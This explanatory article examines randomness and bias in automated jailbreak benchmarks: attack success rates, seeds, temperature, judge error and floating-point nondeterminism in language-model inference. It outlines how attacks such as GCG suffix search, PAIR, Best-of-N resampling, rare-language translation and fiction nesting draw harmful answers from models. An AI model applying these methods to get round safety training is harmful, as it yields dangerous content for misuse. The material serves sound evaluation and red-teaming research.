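# Nondeterminism in automated jailbreak testing, and how to tell a real difference from noise

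## What does a jailbreak success rate measure, and where does chance enter?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse requests for harmful help, such as writing a phishing email. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. People once wrote these prompts by hand, but researchers now mostly use automated tests, in which one program generates the prompts and another classifies the model's answers as harmful or not. The main result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtained an answer classified as harmful. Researchers use it to rank attacks, compare models and claim that a new defence works.

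Two runs of the same test can give different rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, an industry benchmark (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), lists three steps where chance enters: generating the attack prompts, the model's responses and the automated judging.

Suppose a team runs attacks A and B once each on the same 100 harmful requests, against the same model. Attack A succeeds on 62 requests and attack B on 54. Is A the better attack, or would the 8-point gap shrink, vanish or reverse if the team repeated the test?

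### One test from start to finish

The team needs a list of harmful requests. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 in ten categories of misuse, about half written for the benchmark and the rest taken from older collections. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510, and the MLCommons benchmark has 264. Many published tests are smaller, because a strong attack takes a lot of computing time per request. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations with as few as 40 requests.

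The attack turns each request into a prompt that the model is more likely to answer. It may wrap the request in a story, add a string of odd characters, or search through thousands of variants. The model under attack, the target model, then responds. A judge labels the response 1 if it counts as a success for the attack and 0 if it does not, and the ASR is the average of the labels:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i, P_i)$$

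Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th harmful request, $R_i$ is the target model's response to the attack's version of it, and $J$ is the judge's label. For attack A, the sum is 62 and $n$ is 100. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is a little misleading, because the rate counts requests rather than attacks. An attack that tries 500 prompts on one request still adds at most 1 to the sum, and papers differ on whether one success among many attempts is enough to count the request as a success.

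The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a language model with written instructions. None of the automatic judges is very accurate. Chao and colleagues compared six of them with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 examples, and agreement ranged from 56.0% for phrase matching to 90.7% for the best language model. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time on the jailbreak examples. The judge in the MLCommons benchmark wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of harmful ones. Of the candidates Maple and colleagues tried, it had the best balance between the two kinds of error.

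### Tokens, temperature and seeds

A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the tester chooses. Suppose only two tokens are in the running for the start of a response: "I", which would open a refusal, with a logit of 2, and "Sure", with a logit of 1. At temperature 1 the model opens with "Sure" 27% of the time. At temperature 0.5 that falls to 12%, and at temperature 2 it rises to 38%. The model's scores are the same in all three cases, and only the willingness to pick the runner-up has changed.

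Small choices like this can affect the rest of the response because each token depends on the tokens before it. A model that opens with "Sure" often goes on to comply, although Beyer and colleagues note that it can also recover and finish safely.

Greedy decoding does away with the lottery. The model always takes the token with the highest score, which in the example is "I", every time. People also call this temperature zero, since the formula puts all the probability on the top token as $T$ shrinks. Mazeika and colleagues assume greedy decoding throughout HarmBench, and it is still the usual choice in jailbreak research. Beyer and colleagues object that deployed chatbots sample their answers, so a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still produce harmful text a good fraction of the time in use. (Greedy decoding does not quite guarantee identical outputs either, because of rounding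 in the arithmetic.)

When a model samples, the random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that calculates a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence and, with everything else equal, the same response. For instance, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran two of its three target models at temperature 0.8 with the seed set to 0.

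Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but the score still partly reflects the luck of that seed. If attack A scored 62 with seed 0, it might have scored 57 or 66 with seed 1, and the team couldn't find that out by rerunning seed 0.

### Where attacks draw random numbers

Automated attacks differ considerably in how much they depend on chance and where it enters. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the standard example of a search over tokens, adds a string of tokens to the request and keeps changing them to raise the probability that the target model gives to an opening that agrees to help. Gradients estimate how each change would affect that probability, which narrows the choices. Too many remain to test them all, so at each step GCG tests a random batch and keeps the best change. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 passes through the model for one request at default settings.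 Two runs with different seeds test different batches and usually end with different strings. Greedy decoding removes chance from the target model's answer, but not from the search that produced the prompt.

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses a second language model as the attacker. The attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target model's response and a judge's score, and revises the prompt, for several rounds. The main source of chance is the attacker model's sampling, but the target model and the judge add more if they also sample. Since each revision builds on the previous exchange, one different token in the first round can change the rest of the conversation. The number of rounds also varies between studies. Beyer and colleagues report that PAIR takes up to 60 responses per request, whereas Nguyen and colleagues allowed nine.

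The third approach, repeated sampling, involves almost no search. The tester sends the same request repeatedly at a temperature above zero until the judge accepts an answer. A variant called Best-of-N also randomly alters the text each time. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) let it try up to 10,000 altered versions of a request. The attack relies on randomness. If the target model decoded greedily and the prompt never changed, every attempt would return the same answer.

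The judge can also introduce chance, whichever attack the team uses. A language model judge can sample its verdict, so the same response may get a different label on a second reading. Monteuuis and colleagues illustrate this with ten responses, seven plainly harmful and three borderline ones that the judge labels harmful half the time. The measured ASR can then range from 70% to 100%, with no change in the attack or the responses. Each extreme would occur one time in eight.

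### Prompts, runs and bias

People call all of this noise, and they use the same word for at least two other things that behave quite differently.

The choice of test prompts is one source of chance. The 100 requests represent a much larger population of harmful requests, and a different 100 could have given a different rate, even if the model and both attacks behaved the same way every time. Rerunning the test on the same list cannot measure this uncertainty.

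The list is also not quite a random sample. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 prompts and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models. From each category of harm, they then took the 75 prompts that the most models had handled safely, and two reviewers picked 24 of those by hand, favouring short, direct requests that are easy to transform. This is a sensible way to build a test, but the resulting rate describes requests with those properties, not harmful requests in general.

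When the prompts are held fixed, variation between repeated runs comes from the random seeds. The amount of variation depends on the per-prompt success probability, the chance that one fresh attempt on a given prompt succeeds. Suppose an attack averages 58% on each of two sets of 100 prompts. In the first set, it always succeeds on 58 prompts and never on the other 42, so every run returns exactly 58 successes. In the second, it has a 0.58 probability of succeeding on each prompt, so the total varies by several points from run to run. A single run with 58 successes isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

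Then there are fixed differences of setup. These repeat exactly, however often the team reruns the test and whatever seeds it uses, so they are bias and not noise, and averaging over more runs does nothing to them. They can be large:

- Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under several reasonable configurations. With the formatting template that Meta recommends the ASR was 77%, with the default template of a popular software library it was 85%, and with the model's numbers stored at lower precision it was 71%. (GCG draws random numbers, so some of this spread may itself be luck.)
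- Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the response the target model may write can change the ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of earlier work.
- An attack that translates requests into rarely used languages scored 96.0% in Nguyen and colleagues' tests when the judge looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also checked how specific and convincing the answer was. For one target model the team read the 50 final responses, and 31 of them had merely translated the request back into English.
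- The attack's own settings matter as well. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* reports that ASR varies substantially with them, and that new papers often compare themselves with a single configuration of an older attack (*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026)).

It might seem that bias cancels out in a comparison, provided both attacks face the same judge. Sometimes it does not. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate is then, on average,

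$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose attacks A and B both truly succeed on half of the requests, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful responses from each. Attack A tends to produce rambling answers that the judge misclassifies more often, so it wrongly flags 34% of A's harmless responses and 18% of B's. The expected scores are 45 + 17 = 62 for A and 45 + 9 = 54 for B, and the gap comes entirely from the judge's false positives.

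If the judge has the same error rates on both attacks, its errors cannot create a gap like that, but they do shrink a real one, multiplying it by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. For the MLCommons judge this factor is about 0.46, so a measured gap of 8 points would correspond to a true gap of about 17. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) tested eight judges on identical outputs and found that, in one comparison, the choice of judge and cutoff even determined which model appeared more robust. The study covered only two models and two attacks, so it shows that such reversals can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

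All of these problems matter if the team claims that A is the stronger attack, which is the claim researchers usually want to make. If the team claims only that A beat B on these 100 requests, the choice of requests doesn't matter.

### What could explain 62 against 54?

Several quite different stories fit the two numbers:

- Attack A is better against this target model, on requests of this kind in general.
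- The 100 requests happen to suit attack A, and another 100 would have favoured B or neither.
- Attack A had a lucky run, in its search, in the target model's sampled responses or in the judge's verdicts.
- The judge makes more mistakes in favour of attack A.
- The team gave attack A more attempts, longer responses or more careful tuning.

More than one of these can be true at once, and their effects can oppose each other. The totals also don't show how the two attacks compared on each request. With totals of 62 and 54, attack A may have succeeded on every request that B did and on eight more, or the two may have had different outcomes on as many as 84 of the 100 requests.

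## How much do random seeds change the result?

A lucky run is the easiest of these explanations to check, because the team only has to repeat the test with new seeds. But strong attacks are expensive to run, and few studies have repeated them systematically. Judging from those that have, a new seed typically moves the ASR by a few points on a test of 100 requests. It changes the outcomes of many more requests, but most of those changes cancel out in the total.

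The target model's responses are the simplest place to start, since researchers can test them without any attack at all.

### Sending the same request again

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which made 70,080 responses in total. A language model judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. If the label changed when the model answered the same request again, Larsen counted it as a flip. This is the share of requests with at least one flip across the five seeds:

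| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

At temperature 0 the seed should make no difference, and Larsen attributes the flips there to rounding in the computation. Sampling adds more flips, but how many depends on the model. The flip rate for Llama-3.1-8B more than quadruples between temperature 0 and 1.0, while the rate for Qwen3-8B barely changes above 0.3.

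A flip rate of 23.6% is easy to misread because it counts a request the same whether one label in five is unusual or the labels split three to two. The rate also grows with the number of seeds. A request with a 5% chance of an unusual label on each seed has a 23% chance of flipping over five seeds and a 64% chance over 20.

Larsen also checked how often a single response has the same label as the majority of the five. The answer was 97.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 94.2% at temperature 1.0. Taking the majority of three responses instead of one raised the second figure to 97.2%. (These numbers are slightly generous, because the response being checked is itself one of the five.)

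How far would this move a success rate? For Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.0, on average 7.4% of the labels differed from the majority label for their request. Suppose that each of 100 requests has a 7.4% chance of an unusual label. The total then has a standard deviation, roughly its typical distance from the average, of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.074 \times 0.926} \approx 2.6$$

requests. If the same amount of flipping is concentrated in fewer requests, the figure is lower. So the target model's sampling would rarely produce a gap of 8 points by itself, at least under Larsen's conditions.

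Larsen's conditions were milder than those of a jailbreak test. The requests were plain, with no attack, and the models refused 79% to 93% of the time. When a model nearly always refuses a request, the results can't vary much. Within each model, the requests that drew more compliance also had less stable labels, so an attack that gets a model to comply half the time could make the results much noisier. Stability also depends on the mix of requests. Labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text, and it is debatable whether complying with those is harmful.

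Many of the flips are also only partial, from a refusal to a hedged answer or back. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests flipped at least once over all 20 combinations of temperature and seed. This falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. The 11.4% figure is probably the better guide for a jailbreak test that counts a response as a success only if it gives real help with the harmful task.

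The automated judge also contributes to the flip rate. A second language model gave the same label as the first in 89.0% of cases, and when Larsen kept only the responses on which they agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen treats this drop as an upper bound on the judge's contribution, which seems too strong because two language models can make the same mistake. The judge ran at temperature 0, and when Llama-3.1-8B produced identical responses to a request, the labels differed for only 0.2% of requests. Most of the judge's contribution must therefore come from its sensitivity to small changes in wording, and very little from randomness in its labeling.

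### Running the whole attack again

The best evidence on repeated searches comes from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a study of whether different safeguards fail on the same harmful requests. To interpret their results, Alotaibi and Ahmed first had to measure how well repeated runs of the same attack agree when no safeguard is present.

They ran a genetic search three times with independent seeds on the 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The search recombines and mutates stock sentences placed before the request and keeps the versions that make compliance more likely. The first target was Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training. It decoded greedily, so the seed affected the results almost entirely through the search.

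To compare two runs they used φ, the correlation between two lists of successes and failures. It is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they overlap no more than chance would predict. The three pairs of runs on Vicuna-7B gave 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. If both runs have the same success rate $p$, the share of requests on which they differ is

$$2p(1-p)(1-\varphi)$$

With a success rate of 74%, this is about 15 requests in 100. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more readily, and with a second attack in which an attacker model rewrites its own prompts. The last two columns below are calculated from the averages in the first two.

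| Attack and target model | Average ASR | Average φ | Requests with different outcomes in two runs | Successes common to both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, Vicuna-7B | 74% | 0.62 | about 15 of 100 | about 67 |
| Genetic search, Llama-2-7B | 14.7% | 0.30 | about 17 of 100 | about 6 |
| Attacker model, Vicuna-7B | 22% | 0.30 | about 24 of 100 | about 10 |

In the Llama-2 row, each run succeeded on about 15 requests, but two runs had only about six of them in common. A list of the requests that break Llama-2 would therefore mostly reflect luck if it came from a single run of this attack.

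The total number of successes varies much less between runs than the list of requests that succeed. If the 15 differing outcomes on Vicuna-7B are equally likely to favour either run, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of just under 4 points. Two runs of the same attack would then differ by 8 points or more about one time in 20. For the attacker model, it would be roughly one time in eight. Direct measurements are consistent with these estimates. With a guard model screening the prompts and responses, the attacker model succeeded on 22%, 17% and 19% of requests in its three runs.

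Most of the disagreement comes from the search. Alotaibi and Ahmed had the judge grade the same responses twice, taking the majority of repeated verdicts each time, and the two sets of labels agreed at a φ of 0.926. The results of two searches agreed at a φ of only 0.620.

The results also show that two runs are not enough, because a third can undo an apparently clear finding. The first two runs on Llama-2 agreed at 0.504, and no pair of safeguards had failures that overlapped more than that. A third run lowered the average agreement to 0.304, and eight of the 21 pairs had more overlap than this new average. The estimates varied too much to support any conclusion.

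Monteuuis and colleagues varied the seed for a wider set of attacks: Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP (a tree-based variant of PAIR) and Crescendo, which escalates over several turns. They used five target models, two judges and five seeds. For most configurations the ASR varied by at most 20 points between seeds, but for one it varied by 50.

The test set had only ten prompts, which may be why these numbers look much worse than the ones above. Each prompt counts for 10 points, so a 20-point spread means that two prompts changed. (An appendix lists 1,000 prompts, but the main results fit ten prompts and five seeds. For instance, 86% and 32% are 43 and 16 out of 50.) If an attack had a 50% chance of succeeding on each of ten prompts, the best and worst of five runs would differ by about 37 points on average. With 100 prompts of the same kind, each of these spreads would shrink to about a third of its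 size.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the seed doesn't affect the ranking of attacks, and that leaving it out of a paper rarely invalidates a comparison. This is reasonable for attacks whose results are far apart, but it can't be right for close ones. If a seed can move a result by 20 points, a ranking based on one run per attack is only secure when the gap is bigger than that, and a test with ten prompts can't resolve a gap of 8. Readers need the results for several seeds, because printing "seed 0" in the paper wouldn't help them much.

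Other evidence is limited. *LatentBreak* (2025) reports averages and standard deviations over three seeds on 159 HarmBench requests. It describes the deviations as small with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge, but the results varied more with GPT-4 as the judge. The paper presents this as evidence about the judges and gives little information about how much the search contributes to the variation.

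Published results for GCG vary far more than any of this. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists success rates from five papers that range from 23.7% to 88% against Llama-2-7B on AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests. It suggests GCG's randomness is the likely reason, but seeds alone probably can't explain so wide a range. Even if each of 100 requests were a coin flip, the standard deviation of the success rate would be only 5 percentage points. Separate papers also rarely use the same code, settings and judge.

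Luck could matter more here because some versions of GCG search for a single string to attach to every request. One good or bad search then raises or lowers the result on all requests together, so adding requests does not average out the luck. Finding out how much of the 64-point range this accounts for would require rerunning the searches under one setup.

### Chance in the judge's verdict

A judge's verdicts can vary even at temperature 0. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same grading prompt to the same judge twice at that setting, for 6,474 pairs of calls. The numerical score differed in 17.6% of the pairs, and the success label differed in 4.7%. Chao and colleagues had warned in 2024 that GPT-4's verdicts as a judge varied even with a fixed seed.

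Research on AI judges used outside safety testing finds noise of a similar size or larger. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI models 29 tasks and asked them 50 times per task which of two answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their task. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced this rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

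These cases were hard by design, since the two answers were close in quality. The order of the answers also varied at random, which may explain some of the changes. Many tasks were far from the average. The figure was 6% or less for at least half of them, while a few came close to a coin flip. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which compares many more judges on two general benchmarks, found that a single verdict matched the majority verdict over repeated runs for 92% to 99.5% of items, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

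Labels in a jailbreak test probably follow the same pattern, with most of the noise coming from borderline responses. Repeating the verdict and taking the majority makes those labels more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected five verdicts from the judge on every response. One of them then labeled the 341 responses with split verdicts, without seeing the judge's labels. The human label matched the judge's majority 56% of the time, which is about what chance would give.

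### Ten verdicts in a row

Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter metric, Consistency for Attack Success, which counts an attack as successful on a request only if the judge returns a harmful verdict $k$ times in a row. The ordinary ASR is the case where $k$ is 1.

This rule lowers the rate by arithmetic alone. If each verdict has a probability $p$ of being "harmful", and the verdicts are independent, the chance of $k$ in a row is $p^k$. For a response that the judge labels harmful 90% of the time, the chance of ten in a row is

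$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

This calculation largely explains the paper's most dramatic result. When all ten verdicts had to be harmful, one configuration had an ASR of 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1.0. If the higher temperature only made the judge repeat a harmful verdict 90% of the time, the ASR would fall from 86% to 0.86 × 0.9^10, or about 30%.

The experiments don't really support the abstract's claim that published success rates are systematically inflated, or the paper's later claim that requiring several verdicts corrects an upward bias of 12 to 24 points. Raising the judge's temperature lowered the measured ASR. One fresh verdict per response gives a fair estimate of how often this judge would label the responses harmful. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead measures how often the judge would label a response harmful all ten times, which can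 never be higher than the single-verdict rate.

The metric also may not capture the problem that prompted the paper, a jailbreak prompt that worked on only five of ten attempts. With the judge at temperature 0, requiring ten verdicts gave the same ASR as requiring one, which would be expected if all ten verdicts concern the same response. If so, the metric detects a judge whose verdicts vary, but not a target model that refuses half the time.

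Repeated verdicts seem more useful during the search. An attack that stops at the first harmful verdict may have been lucky, and the prompt it returns may fail when retested. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts before accepting a prompt, the ASR measured afterwards rose by up to 30 points.

### More attempts can reverse a ranking

So far, we have looked only at random variation with a fixed number of attempts. When a model samples its responses, the tester must also choose how many to collect, and that number can affect which model looks safer.

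Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran GCG on 100 HarmBench requests. With one response per request, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests against Gemma 3 1B and 37% against Llama 3.1 8B, so Gemma looked safer. When they collected 50 responses per request and counted a success if any of them was harmful, the rates were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

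The number of attempts per request can change which model appears safer. Suppose that one model has a 10% chance of complying each time it receives a request, while another always complies with the same 30% of requests and never with the rest. After one attempt at each request, the rates are 10% and 30%. After 50 attempts, the first model has complied at least once with more than 99% of the requests, while the second is still at 30%. Both rankings are correct, but the first applies to a user who asks once and the second to an attacker who keeps trying.

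Gemma's 8-point disadvantage at 50 responses is small enough that another search might not reproduce it. The disappearance of its 17-point advantage is much harder to attribute to chance.

A ranking of attacks can also reverse when the test setup changes. Nguyen and colleagues compared a rewriting attack, which repeatedly rephrases the request, with DeepInception, which hides it inside layers of fiction. On Vicuna-7B, rewriting succeeded on 64% of 50 requests and DeepInception on 32%, but rewriting could collect up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When both could collect up to five, DeepInception led by 50 percentage points. They also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. They do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

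Repeated sampling can cause even plain requests to be scored as successful attacks. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, none of the 50 requests succeeded against Llama 2 without a jailbreak. When they collected 100 responses to each request at temperature 0.8, still without a jailbreak, the attack success rate was 100% by phrase matching and 50% by their stricter language model judge.

Some of that increase is real. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses. But extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of labeling each harmless response as harmful, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success among 100 harmless responses. Some of the responses Nguyen and colleagues collected were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so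 someone would need to read the apparent successes before treating 50% as Llama 2's true failure rate.

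## Why do outputs differ when sampling is switched off?

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, yet the same prompt often produces different responses, as in Larsen's flips at temperature 0.

Outputs can still differ because computers round numbers to a limited precision, which makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with the number of requests a server processes together. When two tokens have nearly the same score, even a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then builds on a different token.

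### Rounding and the order of addition

Language models store numbers in floating-point formats, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. A longer mantissa lets the format represent numbers that are closer together.

| Format | Total bits | Mantissa bits | Spacing just above 1 | Spacing between 256 and 512 |
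|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.25 |
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 2 |

The spacing doubles at every power of two, so larger numbers have larger rounding errors. BF16 has the coarsest spacing of the three, but developers commonly run language models in it because it covers about the same range as FP32 in half the memory, whereas FP16 cannot represent anything above 65,504.

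Suppose a computer adds 256, 1 and 1, and rounds to BF16 after each step. The exact value of 256 + 1 is 257, which BF16 cannot represent. It lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding the second 1 has the same result. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is 258 exactly:

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 \qquad\qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

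Floating-point addition is not associative in any of these formats, so the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped. In Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 blog post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. They got 102 different results, all extremely close to the exact total of 0.

The BF16 example exaggerates what happens inside a model. Graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips often add up a long sum in higher precision and round to 16 bits only when they store the result. Adding the same numbers in two different orders might then give 256.9999 and 257.0001 before the final rounding. BF16 stores the first as 256 and the second as 258, so a difference of 0.0002 becomes a difference of 2. Totals of 256.3999 and 256.4001 would both be stored as 256.

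Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, observed both effects in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran the same texts through it one at a time and in batches of 32, and compared the gap between the two highest logits at each position. In both 16-bit formats, about half of the gaps did not change. The smallest nonzero change was 0.0625 in BF16 and 0.0078 in FP16, one step in each format for numbers between 8 and 16.

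### How a near-tie changes the response

A small change in the logits usually has no effect on the text. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the two highest logits, and suppose that a different order of addition shifts them by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The model picks the second token instead of the first only if

$$\delta_2 - \delta_1 > z_1 - z_2$$

If the gap on the right is 3, shifts of a few hundredths make no difference. If it is 0.02, they can.

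Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compare two greedy runs on the same question. In the first, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and wrote "know". In the second, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, and wrote "have". The first run's probabilities correspond to a logit gap of 0.125, which is one BF16 step for numbers between 16 and 32. If the logits were in that range, a single step in one of them could have produced the near-tie in the second run.

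Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty checked 32,640 positions in FP16 and found 62 where batching changed the top token. All 62 had a gap below 0.05, although only 4.3% of all positions had a gap that small. When they compared the three formats on one GPU, 320 tokens changed in BF16 (about 1%), 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found similar rates for BF16 in five larger models, with batching changing 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens. The count includes only tokens before the first difference, because two texts are no longer comparable once they diverge. In four of the models, the competing token was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about 10% of the alternatives ranked outside the top 50, so near-ties probably don't explain all the changes in that model.

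Even low rates per token add up, because a response can contain hundreds of tokens. If each token has a 0.5% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change is 39% over 100 tokens and 92% over 500.

Longer responses seem to diverge more often because they contain more near-ties, with little contribution from rounding errors carried over between tokens. Chu and colleagues compared the attention values that the model stores for earlier tokens with those from a reference run. The error stayed at the same low level until the first changed token, then jumped by a factor of 12 or more. Yuan and colleagues, in contrast, describe rounding errors as building up as the response gets longer.

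However, errors can grow within the calculation of a single token. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and followed them through the model's layers. The smallest changes were lost to rounding and left the output identical. Slightly larger ones caused rounding differences that grew rapidly from the early layers onwards, while the largest had effects greater than those of rounding. Harmful requests from AdvBench showed the same mixture of long stable stretches and sudden jumps as general-knowledge questions.

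Islam and colleagues then adjusted one prompt until its top two tokens were almost tied, and mapped which token won as they changed the input by up to 0.00000001. Neighbouring points on the map had different winners about 16% of the time, with no smooth boundary between the areas where each token won. This makes the winner of a near-tie practically impossible to predict. But they changed the inputs artificially, so the experiment doesn't show how often the winner changes in ordinary use of a server.

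After the first changed token, the two responses rarely line up again. *LLM-42* (2026) measured the next stretch of matching tokens after the first difference and found that it was close to zero tokens long for most requests. This measure can overstate how much the responses differ, because one extra word shifts every later token out of position.

Answers that differ in wording often still have the same outcome. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B solve programming problems in BF16 and again in FP16. Only 26.2% of the answers were identical, but 97.6% had the same outcome when the researchers ran the code. Outcomes changed more often in mathematics, where the final answer was correct in one format and wrong in the other for 19% of problems.

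### What rounding does to sampled responses

Near-ties also matter when sampling is on, because they affect how much token probabilities vary between runs. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models 50 times on each test question, batched with other randomly chosen questions, and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The underlying logits varied by similar amounts in both cases.

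The difference comes from the formula that turns logits into probabilities. With two candidate tokens at temperature 1, a small shift $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes the first token's probability $p$ by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

For a shift of 0.0625, this is 1.6 percentage points when $p$ is 0.5 and only 0.06 points when $p$ is 0.99.

A fixed seed therefore doesn't guarantee the same sampled response. The seed fixes the random number, but rounding moves the cutoff between the two tokens. In this example, one draw in 64 would select the other token. For a tester who uses a new seed each time, rounding adds little variation compared with sampling.

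### Why does the order of addition change?

The common explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of calculations in parallel, and they don't always finish in the same order. If the software adds each partial result to a total as it arrives, the order of addition is partly random. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation and attribute the order to how the GPU schedules its threads.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that the order in which a GPU's results arrive usually doesn't explain why a language model's outputs differ. Some GPU programs add results in order of arrival, but the ones that calculate a model's next token normally don't need to. The company shows that a GPU can multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and get bit-for-bit identical results. It argues that a server would normally return the same responses if it processed exactly the same batch of requests again.

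A server processes requests from many users together in a batch because this is faster, and the size of the batch changes with how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the software divides up the work.

Suppose one step of the calculation needs a sum of 4,000 products for each request. A large batch provides enough work to keep every processor core busy, so one core can add all 4,000 products for a given request. With a single request, that approach would leave most cores idle, so the software may instead split the sum into four parts of 1,000, give each part to a different core and add the four subtotals. The rounding can differ between the two methods, even though the exact total is the same.

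A calculation is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on which other requests, or how many, the server processes with it. Standard software for running language models generally lacks this property. Users cannot see or control the server's load, so its responses look random to them even if every calculation is repeatable.

To show the effect, He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. They generated 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". The other differences appeared later.

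With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 responses were identical, as the batch-size explanation predicts. This isn't conclusive, because the new software would also have removed any additions done in order of arrival. The repeated matrix multiplication is more direct evidence against random timing, though it covers only one operation.

Later experiments mostly support them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every text twice alone before batching it, and the model picked the same tokens both times. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical error statistics, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern for one prompt and one model, Qwen3-8B. The response was the same when the prompt ran alone, in batches of 32 or 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. It changed only in a batch of eight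 copies, at token 58.

Fu and colleagues still attribute the variation to parallel execution, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations. The accompanying questions were random and presumably differed in length, which alone could have changed how the software divided the work.

Nor is there a simple rule for which batch sizes are safest:

- In the tests by Fu and colleagues, token probabilities varied more with larger batches.
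- Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches.
- Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no relationship between batch size and the typical size of the error, which varied by 3% between batches of 2 and 64.

The three studies used different models, hardware and measures, so they may all be right about their own setups.

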